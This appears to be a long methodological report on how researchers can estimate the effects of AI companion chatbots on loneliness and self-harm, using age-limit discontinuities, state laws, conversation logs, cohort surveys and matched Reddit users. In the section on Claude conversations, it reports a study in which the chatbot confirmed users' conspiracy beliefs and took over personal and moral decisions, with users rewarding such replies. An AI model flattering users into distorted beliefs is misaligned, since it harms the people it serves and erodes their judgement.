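Data from before the age limit can help show whether something other than the chat raises loneliness at 18. Both 17- and 18-year-olds could use the chat then, so any jump in loneliness at 18 must have had causes other than gaining access to it.

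| | Just under 18 | Just over 18 | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the chat, before the limit | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Used the chat, after the limit | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| Loneliness, before the limit | 20.0 | 20.3 | 0.3 |
| Loneliness, after the limit | 19.9 | 20.3 | 0.4 |

A researcher with only the later data would divide 0.4 by 0.05 and conclude that using the chat makes people 8 points lonelier. But 0.3 points of the jump already existed before the limit took effect. Dividing the remaining 0.1 by 0.05 gives an effect of 2 points (0.2 SD), a quarter of the first estimate.

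This correction assumes that everything else that changes at 18 had the same effect in both periods. That is doubtful because more states were introducing age checks on pornography, and OpenAI planned to allow erotica for adults on ChatGPT. If another chatbot's rules also change at 18, the jump measures the combined effect of both changes.

Changes that happen at around 18, but not on the birthday, are less of a problem. Most American pupils finish school in early summer, whether they turned 18 in February or won't until August. But the date of the survey matters, because some states sort children into school years by whether they were born before 1 September. In a survey there in the first week of September, most people who had just turned 18 would have left school, while those about to turn 18 would have a year to go. In a March survey, both groups would mostly be in the same class.

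The way researchers recruit can also create a false jump. A 17-year-old usually needs a parent's permission to join a study, but an 18-year-old doesn't, so the older group might include more people who hide their problems from their parents. To avoid this, researchers could recruit everyone at 17, with permission, and follow them past their 18th birthdays. Hospital records avoid the permission problem, but many patients move from children's to adult services at 18, so recorded self-harm could change even if actual self-harm didn't.

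In the example, 5% of people just under 18 still use the chat because they gave a false age. This narrows the difference in use between the two age groups, but it doesn't bias the estimate as long as researchers know everyone's real age. If researchers rely on the app's records instead, they will count the teenagers who lied as adults. These teenagers may be the most attached users, and if they are also the loneliest, adults will seem lonelier than they are and access will look more harmful.

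Teenagers may also move to another app, as many pornography viewers moved to sites that ignored the age checks. If 17-year-olds use a different companion until they turn 18, loneliness may not jump at that age, even if all such apps are harmful. Researchers therefore need to record total time with AI companions, not just time on Character.AI.

The 0.1-point difference in the example is 0.01 standard deviations, so even a simple comparison of averages would need about 314,000 people in each of the four groups for an 80% chance of detecting it. Fitting lines would require more people. Only sources like hospital or insurance records would be large enough, and they cover treatment rather than loneliness.

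A study limited to people who had used the app at 16 would need far fewer participants. If the limit changed use for half of them instead of 5% of everybody, the difference would be 1 point and about 3,100 people in each group would be enough. But only the company could easily identify these people, and researchers can't now measure how lonely they were before November 2025. Researchers should also avoid the weeks just after the limit began, when some 17-year-olds may have been grieving for a lost companion.

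Even a perfect study of this kind would mostly miss slow harm, because somebody who turned 18 two weeks ago has had only two weeks of legal access. Alcohol can hurt people on the first night, so it can produce a jump at the age limit. If an AI companion replaces a person's friends over a year, loneliness will instead start to rise more steeply after 18, which would appear in k (the change in slope) and not in j (the jump). A change in slope is harder to interpret because by 19 many people have also left home, started work or gone to university.

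### Comparing states

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires companies to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. California's law, in force since 1 January 2026, has similar rules on suicide. When a company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours during a continuing conversation to take a break. Other states have passed companion laws, so researchers could treat the laws as a staggered roll-out.

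| Change | Treated group | Comparison group | Outcome data | Main threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI's age limit | Users aged 16 and 17 | Users aged 18 and 19 | Repeated surveys, total companion use | False ages, other apps, grief |
| New York's law | New York residents | Residents of states without a law | Emergency visits for self-harm | Companies applying the rules nationwide |
| California's reminders for minors | Californian minors | Californian adults, minors in other states | Late-night use, sleep, surveys | False ages, few conversations lasting three hours |
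| Later state laws | Residents after their law starts | Residents of states whose laws start later | Emergency visits, surveys | Phone bans and other new laws for teenagers |

The comparison between states could show no effect even if the laws work. A company may find it easier to give all American users the same safeguards than to run a different chatbot in each state. Suppose break reminders cut late-night use by 10% and a company introduces them everywhere on the day California's law begins. Late-night use then falls equally in California and Texas, and a difference-in-differences analysis gives an effect of zero. Researchers can check for this by using test accounts in different states to record which reminders and crisis messages appear.

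Timing is another problem, because New York's law, Character.AI's limit and California's law all began within about two months. A researcher who compared Californian teenagers in October and February would attribute the effects of Character.AI's limit to the state's law. Comparing the change in California with the change in Texas over the same months would help, since the limit applied in both states, but only if the app had been about equally popular in each.

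Researchers also can't use these laws as an instrumental variable to estimate how time spent with an AI companion affects self-harm. A referral to a crisis line might prevent a suicide attempt by someone who keeps using the app as much as before. Dividing the fall in self-harm by the fall in hours would wrongly attribute the whole improvement to less time on the app. At best, researchers can use the laws to estimate the combined effect of the safeguards.

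From July 2027, California will require companies to report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots have made. But a rise in referrals could mean either that more users were in distress or that the software had become better at detecting it. To tell which, researchers would need to compare the referrals with a separate record of self-harm, such as emergency visits, over the same period.

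## What can conversation logs and usage records show?

A company that counts crisis referrals has to record what its chatbot tells people. Researchers can use the same records to see what users confide, how the chatbot replies and how many hours people spend with it. These log studies use records that platforms hold or users donate. They expose nobody to anything new and can include people too ill for a trial. But the records don't show how the same people would have fared without the chatbot.

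### From conversations to percentages

Researchers first have to decide whether to sample conversations or people. Suppose 99 users have one conversation a week each, and one user has 101. That one user will account for about half of a random sample of conversations but only 1% of a random sample of users, so a percentage of conversations shouldn't be read as a percentage of people. Researchers interested in heavy users may also need to look for them deliberately. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* compared randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode with the 1,000 people who sent the most messages in that mode on a given day, and kept adding new heavy users as the study went on.

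Because no team could read millions of conversations, and most users wouldn't want one to, researchers have a language model read each conversation and answer fixed questions about it. OpenAI's software started with five broad questions, such as whether a conversation suggested loneliness or dependence. If the answer to one was yes, the software moved on to narrower questions, such as whether the chatbot had used a pet name. The researchers stored only the answers. Anthropic's tool, Clio, also groups similar conversations and describes each group in general terms, without names or other identifying details.

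People then check a small number of the labels. For Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), three people labelled 100 conversations from users who had agreed to share them. Their labels for conversation type matched the model's 84% of the time, according to the *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025). Users who share conversations, for example by reporting a bug, may write differently from other users, so the agreement rate may not hold for the whole sample.

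A survey can add some of what the conversations leave out. OpenAI showed a short questionnaire to both groups of voice users and linked the 4,076 responses to their accounts. People who considered ChatGPT a friend expressed affection for it in a larger share of their conversations. Although the study covered 3 million conversations, this finding is based on only about 400 people who had answered the questionnaire and held most of their conversations in English, the only language the software analysed.

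### What the records contain

Usage records measure exposure better than memory does, as research on video games has shown. In *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being* (2021), Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski obtained the playing times of 3,274 people from the makers of two games. Players tended to overestimate how long they had played, and their estimates matched the records only loosely.

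If such errors are random, they make real effects look smaller. Suppose the true correlation between hours of use and loneliness is 0.2, and reported hours correlate with recorded hours at 0.5. A survey will then find a correlation of only about 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. But if lonely people exaggerate their hours more than others do, a survey could find a link that doesn't exist.

Even studies that used recorded hours found only tiny effects of gaming on well-being. Johannes and colleagues found that people who played more were slightly happier. In *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (2022), Vuorre and colleagues followed almost 39,000 players of seven games for six weeks and found little or no effect in either direction. They estimated that an average player would need to play about ten more hours a day than usual to notice a difference. However, only a small share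 of the players they invited took part, and people who had already quit a game because it made them miserable were probably not among them.

Chatbot logs also record content, so researchers can distinguish an hour spent on algebra from one spent talking about suicide. Because the logs record timing too, they can show whether a user mentioned hopelessness before or after her use increased.

For the fifteen-year-old who began to cut herself a few months after installing a companion app, the log would show how her hours on the app grew, when she first mentioned cutting, and whether the app urged her to tell someone. But it would begin in September, when she installed the app, so it couldn't show whether she was already getting worse in August, as the school counsellor thinks. It also wouldn't show that she left her club unless she mentioned it, and it would contain nothing about similar girls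 who never installed the app. If she stopped using the app in January, the log wouldn't show whether she had recovered, switched to another app or gone into hospital.

### When most alarms are false

Serious harm is rare, which makes it hard to count. In an invented example, 0.1% of a million conversations involve a real crisis. Detection software catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

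| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real crisis | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| No crisis | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,890 flagged conversations, 92% are false alarms. A researcher who took the flags at face value would report a crisis in 1.09% of conversations, eleven times the true figure. She could correct this if she knew how often the software makes each kind of mistake:

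true rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Here, that gives (0.01089 − 0.01) ÷ (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, or 0.1%, which is the true rate. But if she thought the false-positive rate was 1.05% instead of 1%, she would get 0.04%, less than half the true rate.

She could also have people read a sample of 1,000 flagged conversations. They would find about 83 real crises, and from that share she could estimate how many flags to discard. Missed cases are much harder to find. The software missed 100, about one in every 10,000 unflagged conversations, so her readers would have to go through tens of thousands to find a handful.

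OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known estimates of this kind. In a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, the first two figures amount to 560,000 and 1.2 million people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

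OpenAI warns that its software can't catch a useful share of real cases without some false positives. The announcement gives no error rates for this detection, so readers can't make the correction above. It reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, but they were judging whether the chatbot's replies were acceptable, not whether users were in crisis.

Even exact counts wouldn't show that ChatGPT caused any of these crises, since some of its 800 million users would be suicidal in any given week even if they had never used it.

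### What the companies found

In the companies' studies, emotional use is a small part of what people do with general-purpose chatbots. Anthropic examined about 4.5 million Claude conversations from April 2025 and classified 2.9% as emotional or personal, with companionship and role-play together making up less than 0.5%. These figures depend on how emotional use is defined, and Anthropic had excluded requests to write stories and other content. About 6% of the million conversations in another Anthropic analysis involved people seeking personal advice, such as whether to leave a relationship or take a job, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*.

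A small average can hide a few people who use a chatbot very differently. In the OpenAI study, most heavy voice users rarely or never showed any particular sign of emotional use, but a few showed one in more than half of their conversations. Over three months, most people's emotional use stayed level or fell, while a minority's rose. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in people's lives had caused the increases.

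Anthropic found that users' messages became slightly more positive during emotional conversations. This is weak evidence of benefit, because people often begin by describing a problem and then discuss it more calmly. The software that scored the messages also measured only their tone. Its instructions gave "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of positive sentiment, although a clinician might find that sentence alarming.

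In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for ones that might weaken users' judgement. One model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on whether the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over their personal decisions. A severe risk of distorted beliefs, for instance because Claude had confirmed a user's belief that they were the target of a conspiracy, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe risk appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of conversations about software.

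The human checks leave doubt about how accurate the model's "severe" ratings are. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a model that rated every moderate conversation as severe would also pass that test. If the model wrongly rated 0.05% of conversations as severe, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076% rated severe.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that users had been harmed, such as regret at having sent a message that Claude wrote. In 0.048% of conversations, they found evidence that people had adopted distorted beliefs. They consider this a likely minimum, since someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so. That is plausible, but any false alarms would make the estimate too high.

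Users gave a thumbs-up to the risky conversations more often than to conversations on average. A company that trains its chatbot to win approval could therefore make the problem worse without being able to see it in its satisfaction ratings.

### Twelve per cent or ninety-three?

Character.AI hosts chatbots that play characters, including friends and romantic partners. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Of these, 237 also donated conversations, totaling 4,664 sessions.

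Only 12% of the people surveyed chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. But 51% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe the chatbot they used most, and 93% of the donors had at least one conversation that the software classified as companion-like.

The answers don't necessarily contradict each other, because someone who mainly wants entertainment can still have one intimate conversation. A love scene in a role-played story could also count. Counting everyone who had "at least one" such conversation also magnifies classification errors. Donors shared an average of about 20 sessions each. If the software wrongly labelled 7% of ordinary sessions as companion-like, a person with 20 ordinary sessions would have a 77% chance (1 − 0.93²⁰) of at least one false label. Error probably doesn't explain most of the result, though, since people sought emotional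 or social support in 80% of the donated sessions. A survey that asks only about the main reason will therefore put many people who use chatbots as companions in the comparison group.

The researchers measured companionship by people's main reason for using the chatbot, how they described it, and the share of their donated sessions that were companion-like. More companionship went with lower well-being on all three measures. The link was stronger among people who used chatbots intensively or were willing to confide a lot, but this pattern was significant only when companionship was measured by people's main reason for use.

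Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) has a stronger headline than these data support. Zhang and colleagues measured well-being only once, and they acknowledge that unhappy people may have been more likely to look for an AI companion.

| Study | Sample | What researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude conversations | Companionship or role-play | Under 0.5% of conversations |
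| OpenAI | Weekly ChatGPT users | Potentially heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% of users |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude conversations | Severe risk of distorted beliefs | 0.076% of conversations |
| Zhang and colleagues | Donated Character.AI sessions | Seeking emotional or social support | 80% of sessions |

Much of the contrast arises because people go to Character.AI to talk to characters and to Claude mostly for work. Parents therefore can't learn much about companion apps from the Claude and ChatGPT figures.

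### Adding chance to the logs

Logs can show cause and effect if exposure is random, as it is in a company's A/B tests. Suppose a company gives a random 1% of accounts a chatbot that remembers past conversations, and compares them with another random 1% that keep the old version. If people with the new version talk to it more after midnight, and the difference is too large to be due to chance, the memory feature caused it.

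The four-week OpenAI and MIT trial assigned voices at random, so its conversation logs provide evidence about the voice's effects. Researchers classified the trial's 31,857 conversations for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* and found that the chatbot showed more emotional cues with the expressive voice than with the neutral one. Users didn't consistently show more emotional cues in return.

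Even with random assignment, researchers can reach the wrong conclusion if they study only the people who stay. Suppose 1,000 people get an ordinary chatbot and 1,000 get a clingy one, and 100 in each group are distressed throughout. Half of the distressed people quit the ordinary chatbot, and nobody else in either group quits. Among the remaining users, about 5% of those with the ordinary chatbot are distressed (50 of 950), compared with 10% of those with the clingy one (100 of 1,000). The clingy chatbot seems to have doubled distress, although it made nobody feel worse. To avoid this mistake, the company has to follow up everyone it assigned, including those who left.

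In conversations on which users had sent feedback, Sharma's team found that moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May, when Anthropic released new models. The new models may have caused the increase, but different people may also have started sending feedback. Anthropic could have used a random release to explain this trend too, by giving the new models to a random half of its users for the first month and comparing the two halves.

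OpenAI's researchers believe users should know about any experiment on their emotional well-being and agree to it first. Requiring consent would leave out people who refuse, but a company could still randomly assign those who agree to different groups.

### Who holds the records

OpenAI and Anthropic ran or helped to run most of these studies, and they decided which weeks to examine, what to count and whether to publish. Both have published the instructions they gave their classifiers, so outsiders can try the methods on other conversations. But outsiders can't repeat the analysis on the original conversations or find out what else a company looked at. This could allow the kind of publication bias that affected research on violent games, although companies do sometimes publish unwelcome results, such as Sharma's finding about thumbs-up ratings.

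With data donation, researchers don't need the company's cooperation, because users download their own conversations and hand them over. It also makes consent simple and lets researchers ask donors about the rest of their lives. The disadvantage is selection bias. Zhang's donors had to install a browser extension, and they chose which conversations to share. The researchers adjusted for differences between donors and other participants, but no adjustment can recover conversations that donors were too ashamed to share.

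Researchers may soon also be able to get data from ChatGPT under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so as of early December 2026, researchers can't yet use Article 40 to demand this data.

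*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that researchers who pass an official vetting process will be able to request data for studies of "systemic risks", which include harm to minors and to mental well-being. Others, including researchers at non-profits, will have a right only to publicly accessible data, which excludes private conversations.

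Even vetted researchers may not get access to conversations. The Commission designated ChatGPT because of its search function, and many chats involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but the question is still open. The Act also never defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms use this gap to offer only aggregated, anonymized datasets. A platform might then comply by releasing a table of average hours per user, which wouldn't show what a chatbot told a suicidal teenager.

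Companion apps with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU fall outside these rules, however heavily people use them. Enforcement can also be slow. In July 2026, the Commission gave the social network X another six months to carry out its plan for transparency and researcher access, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). Gardener (2026) reports in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* that an expert taskforce in Britain found researchers still face significant barriers to getting this data.

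Reddit, which the Commission designated on the same day as ChatGPT, may be more useful at first because many users of AI companions discuss them there in public. Researchers studying private conversations will also need users' permission to link those conversations to surveys or medical records, since a chatbot company usually doesn't know whether someone who stopped writing has recovered or is in hospital.

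## What can be learned by following users over time or matching them with non-users?

Researchers who survey the same people repeatedly can follow them even after they leave an app. If someone had surveyed the fifteen-year-old girl every month since spring, we would know whether she was already getting worse in August, before she installed the companion. We still wouldn't know how she would have fared without it. To estimate that, researchers can compare her with similar people who never used one, or the months when she used it more with those when she used it less.

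### Which came first?

A longitudinal cohort is a group of people whom researchers measure repeatedly over months or years. Researchers often analyse it with a cross-lagged model, which uses people's answers in one survey to predict their answers in the next:

later loneliness = a + b·(earlier loneliness) + c·(earlier use)

later use = d + e·(earlier use) + f·(earlier loneliness)

The coefficient c measures whether people who used a chatbot more were lonelier in the second survey than others who had been equally lonely in the first. In the other direction, f measures whether lonelier people went on to use chatbots more than others who had started with the same amount of use. The model seems to separate the two directions because a cause has to come before its effect.

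But two people who are equally lonely on the day of a survey may not be equally lonely in general. In an invented example, Anna and Beth both score 5 out of 10 for loneliness. Anna usually scores 7 and is having a good month, while Beth usually scores 3 and is having a bad one. Anna talks to a companion chatbot every day because she is usually lonely, and Beth doesn't use one. By the next survey, both are back to their usual scores. A researcher would find that the two women started out equally lonely and only the chatbot user got lonelier, even though the chatbot had no effect on her loneliness.

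The resulting error can be large. Suppose shyness, which hardly changes, accounts for half the variation between people in both loneliness and chatbot use, and the rest is random fluctuation. Even if chatbots had no effect, c would be 0.33, meaning that people who used chatbots 1 SD more than others who had seemed equally lonely at the start would end up 0.33 SD lonelier.

Within-person models avoid this by comparing people with themselves. They estimate each person's normal level of chatbot use and loneliness, then test whether people who use a chatbot more than is usual for them are lonelier than usual in the next survey. Shyness, upbringing and genes affect a person's normal levels, so the comparison already accounts for them. These models usually need at least three surveys, because two are too few to separate a person's normal level from a temporary change.

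These models don't remove the effects of events that happen between surveys, such as a break-up. They also hide steady harm. If Anna uses a companion for two hours a day throughout the study and this keeps her lonely, her loneliness will look like part of her personality.

The time between surveys also matters. In *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness*, Marttila, Koivula and colleagues (2026) analysed six surveys of 753 Finnish adults, taken six months apart. When people had more trouble than usual controlling their internet use, they were also lonelier than usual in the same survey. But neither problem predicted the other six or twelve months later. The researchers suggest that the two may affect each other over shorter periods. For example, if a burst of heavy use made someone 0.2 SD lonelier and the effect halved every month, only about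 0.003 SD would remain after six months. The same-survey link alone can't show whether either problem causes the other, since a bad month at work could cause both.

### Four surveys in a year

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that the surveys were four months apart and that 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four. Each survey asked how often people had used chatbots in the past four months for social purposes such as companionship, regular conversation or advice on life decisions. In each survey, 26% to 30% reported doing so.

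Folk and Dunn found that when people's social use of chatbots increased, they tended to feel more emotionally isolated in the next survey. People who felt more isolated also went on to use chatbots more. But Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

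Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that feelings of isolation come and go, while social connection is closer to a stable self-image, which a few months of chatbot use probably wouldn't change. This is plausible, but a single question is usually a noisier measure than a scale, and the research on violent games showed how much conclusions can depend on the measure chosen. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. A new study that named in advance the isolation question as its main outcome would be a fairer test.

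The four months between surveys is also only a rough measure of the time between chatbot use and isolation. Each survey asks about the whole period since the last one, so isolation reported in one survey could have followed use reported in the previous one by anywhere from a few days to almost eight months. And the questions don't distinguish between someone who asks a chatbot whether to take a job and someone who talks to it every night.

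Folk and Dunn asked about major life events, including moving house, break-ups, new relationships and becoming a parent. None of these was associated with a later increase in chatbot use, which makes them less likely to explain the result. But questions about major events would miss a slowly worsening depression. In 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, Folk calls the effects small in both directions. He cautions against calling them a spiral, because something else in people's lives could be increasing both their loneliness and their chatbot use.

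### A year on Character.AI

Several of the researchers who collected the donated Character.AI conversations have also followed users of the app over time. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American adults, and then 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how intensively people used chatbots, whether they did so for companionship and how willing they were to confide in chatbots. They measured well-being with six questions on matters such as life satisfaction, loneliness and support from others.

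None of the three kinds of use in the first survey directly predicted well-being in the second, after adjustment for earlier well-being and later use. For intensity of use, the estimate was −0.03 SD, well within the range of chance. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report that sustained use was associated with lower well-being, because they also estimated an indirect path:

indirect association = (earlier use → later use) × (later use → later well-being)

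For intensity, this product was also −0.03, and it was statistically significant. Only the first part of the path has a clear order in time, because people reported their later use and their later well-being in the same survey. The order is also unclear for the explanation that chatbots displace human company. People who used chatbots more at follow-up spent less time with others in person, and those who did had lower well-being, but the researchers measured in-person time only in the second survey.

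If a man loses his job a month before that survey, he may feel worse, see fewer people and spend his evenings on Character.AI. The analysis would count these changes as evidence that chatbots lower well-being by keeping people away from each other. Zhang and colleagues tested whether timing mattered by replacing later use with mixtures of earlier and later use. The association stayed negative but weakened as they gave more weight to earlier use. This would happen if recent use did the most harm or if unhappiness drove recent use.

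The direct and indirect parts for intensity add up to about −0.06 SD. This total resembles a cross-lagged effect because it links earlier use to later well-being. But two surveys aren't enough to tell whether heavy users became less happy or, like Anna, had always been less happy than they seemed on the day of the first survey.

About 63% of the original participants did not take the second survey, which could bias the result in either direction. In an invented example, a study starts with 400 heavy users and 400 light users. A year later, half of each group feel better and half worse, so the amount of use made no difference.

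| | Feel better and answer | Feel worse and answer | Share of answers from people who feel worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light users | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 50% |
| Heavy users | 40 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 71% |

Heavy use now looks harmful because many of the heavy users who recovered lost interest and dropped out of the study. If those who felt worst had dropped out instead, heavy use would have looked beneficial.

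In the real study, people who were less happy and used chatbots less intensively at the start were more likely to return for the second survey. This makes the published averages misleading. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the first figure covers all 1,182 people and the second only those who returned, so at least part of the drop could be due to who returned.

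Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for dropout by estimating each person's chance of returning. This kind of correction works best with a variable that affects whether people return but is unrelated to their well-being. One possible candidate was the number of tasks each person had previously completed on Prolific, the recruitment site, because people who had completed more were more likely to return. But someone who does thousands of online tasks may also spend more time at home alone, which could affect their well-being. Most of the missing people had stopped using Prolific. That could be harmless, but it could bias the results if they stopped because they had found a job or become too ill to work.

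### Cohorts of teenagers

Much of the evidence on teenagers still comes from surveys that question each person once. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025, asking how often they sought mental health advice from chatbots and how helpful they found it. The survey can show how common seeking such advice is, but not what happens to those who do it.

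To evaluate the social media age limit, Australia's online safety regulator has surveyed the same children twice, a few months apart, and asked how often they used AI chatbots, assistants and companions. With more surveys, its data could support a within-person analysis. But the question about frequency doesn't measure how long a child talks to a companion or what they talk about.

*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* uses three surveys of older students over a short period to test two opposing effects. Supportive replies might comfort lonely students, but they might also make conversations with real people feel more uncomfortable. If both happened, the average effect could be close to zero. The exposure is how supported students feel by chatbots, not how much they use them. A student who is already becoming depressed may feel unsupported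 by everyone, including a chatbot.

Cohort studies should also record when people started using AI. In the trial where ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks, Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell more among people with older accounts, while their usual daily time on AI made no difference. Early adopters may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that effects build up over time. But if effects do build up, a survey covering only the past week will miss much of the exposure.

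To study an AI companion's effect on teenagers, researchers would ideally recruit them before they had used one. They could ask a few questions every week or two, send a longer questionnaire every few months, and collect usage times from the teenagers' phones. The frequent questions would pick up effects that fade quickly, and the longer questionnaires could detect a gradual loss of friends.

### Finding similar non-users

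Researchers can look for users and similar non-users in existing records instead of waiting years for a new cohort to grow up. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with Reddit posts in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*. They collected 47,923 posts that 10,643 people made in the main Replika forum between January 2023 and February 2025. They classified the 3,451 people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" as active users. They treated each active user's first post or comment in any of seven Replika forums as the start of use, and collected everything that person wrote on Reddit in the year before and the year after.

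They built three comparison groups:

- people who posted in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini,
- people who posted in forums about Amazon's Alexa or Google Assistant,
- people who posted about films or cute animals and did not post about AI assistants at all.

The last group had no natural starting date, so the researchers gave its members dates in the same pattern as the Replika users' dates. Each comparison addresses a different question. For example, if Replika users became more distressed than film fans but not more than ChatGPT users, the cause might be chatbots in general or something about the people who like them.

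Replika users differ from non-users in many ways, and hardly any user has an exact match among the non-users. Researchers therefore often combine all the measured characteristics into a propensity score, the estimated probability that a person with those characteristics is a user. They then compare users and non-users with similar scores.

| Propensity score | Users who post about loneliness | Non-users who do | Difference |
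|---|---|---|---|
| High (80 users, 20 non-users) | 30% | 25% | 5 points |
| Low (20 users, 80 non-users) | 12% | 7% | 5 points |
| Everyone | 26.4% | 10.6% | 15.8 points |

More than two-thirds of the raw gap exists because people who post about loneliness are also more likely to use Replika. Within each row, that difference largely disappears.

Yuan and colleagues matched Replika users with non-users using scores based on how often people posted, the 500 most common words, the emotional tone of their writing, and signs of grief, loneliness and mental illness. They divided the scores into 100 bands and dropped those with too few people to compare, which left 1,984 Replika users in the final analysis. On the least balanced characteristic, users and non-users still differed by 0.23 standard deviations. That was within the researchers' limit of 0.25, but it is larger than most of the effects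 found in chatbot trials.

Finally, they used difference-in-differences to remove any remaining difference that stayed constant over time. The table shows the extra change among Replika users, in percentage points of posts.

| Posts expressing | Compared with chatbot users | Compared with voice assistant users | Compared with people who didn't post about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
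| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Anxiety | +0.68 | +0.28 (not significant) | +0.54 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |

Replika users also wrote more about relationships with other people, which the researchers see as a possible benefit. In a separate analysis, Yuan and colleagues compared the matched groups directly and found differences in loneliness of 63% to 106%. These percentages sound more alarming than half a percentage point because few posts express loneliness. For example, a rise from 0.5% to 1% of posts is only half a percentage point, but it doubles the rate.

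### Did Replika cause the difference?

The effects look less dramatic in the paper's figures on average change than in its percentages. Loneliness hardly changed in the Replika users' posts but fell in all three comparison groups, which accounts for most of the gap. So the loneliness result depends on assuming that Replika users would also have become less lonely without the app. But a non-user matched to a very lonely Replika user may be a usually cheerful person having a bad year. That person's posts will become less lonely anyway, while the Replika user's may not. Suicidal expression is harder to explain this way, because it rose among Replika users as well as falling in the comparison groups.

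The starting date is another weakness, since a person may have used Replika before she first posted about it. If she installed the app in August and first posted in February, she already had Replika for half of her "before" year. Any harm it did in those six months would raise the baseline and make the estimated effect too small.

People may also post because something has gone wrong. Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, a month into the period from which Yuan and colleagues drew their users, and posts on its forums roughly quadrupled. Someone who had used the app happily for two years and first posted to complain about the update would enter the study at a low point in her relationship with the app. Her later distress would be counted as an effect of using Replika, although it came from the change to the app. Yuan and colleagues could test for this by leaving out everyone who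 first posted in the weeks after the update.

A more basic problem is that people often turn to a companion because their lives are already getting worse. According to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, the 18 users of AI companions whom Yuan and colleagues also interviewed often said they had turned to one during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship. The researchers checked that the groups had followed similar trends in the year before the starting date, but this can't rule out a break-up in the last week of that year.

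The interviews provide some evidence of how harm might happen. One participant no longer saw the need for friends and said, "I feel like Replika is enough for me." She had tried to spend more time with people but ended up in bed, chatting with Replika. Another participant used a chatbot to rehearse a conversation with a friend. These accounts make both harm and benefit believable but don't show which is more common.

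Posts are also an imperfect measure of feelings. The researchers collected people's entire Reddit histories, so the later posts may include those in the Replika forums, where loneliness is a normal subject. A person might write about it more often just because she has found people to discuss it with. Aalto University calls the study one of the first causal examinations of its kind. The researchers are more cautious in the paper, where they write that the design can't establish true causality because events they couldn't measure may have confounded the results.

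### Writing down the trial first

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by describing the randomized trial they would have liked to run, then copying it as closely as existing data allow. The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins call this target trial emulation. Researchers could use it to study AI companions.

| Decision | In the trial | In existing data |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Adults who have never used a companion | Adults with no companion app in their past phone records |
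| What to compare | A companion app with a diary app | People who chose to install one or the other |
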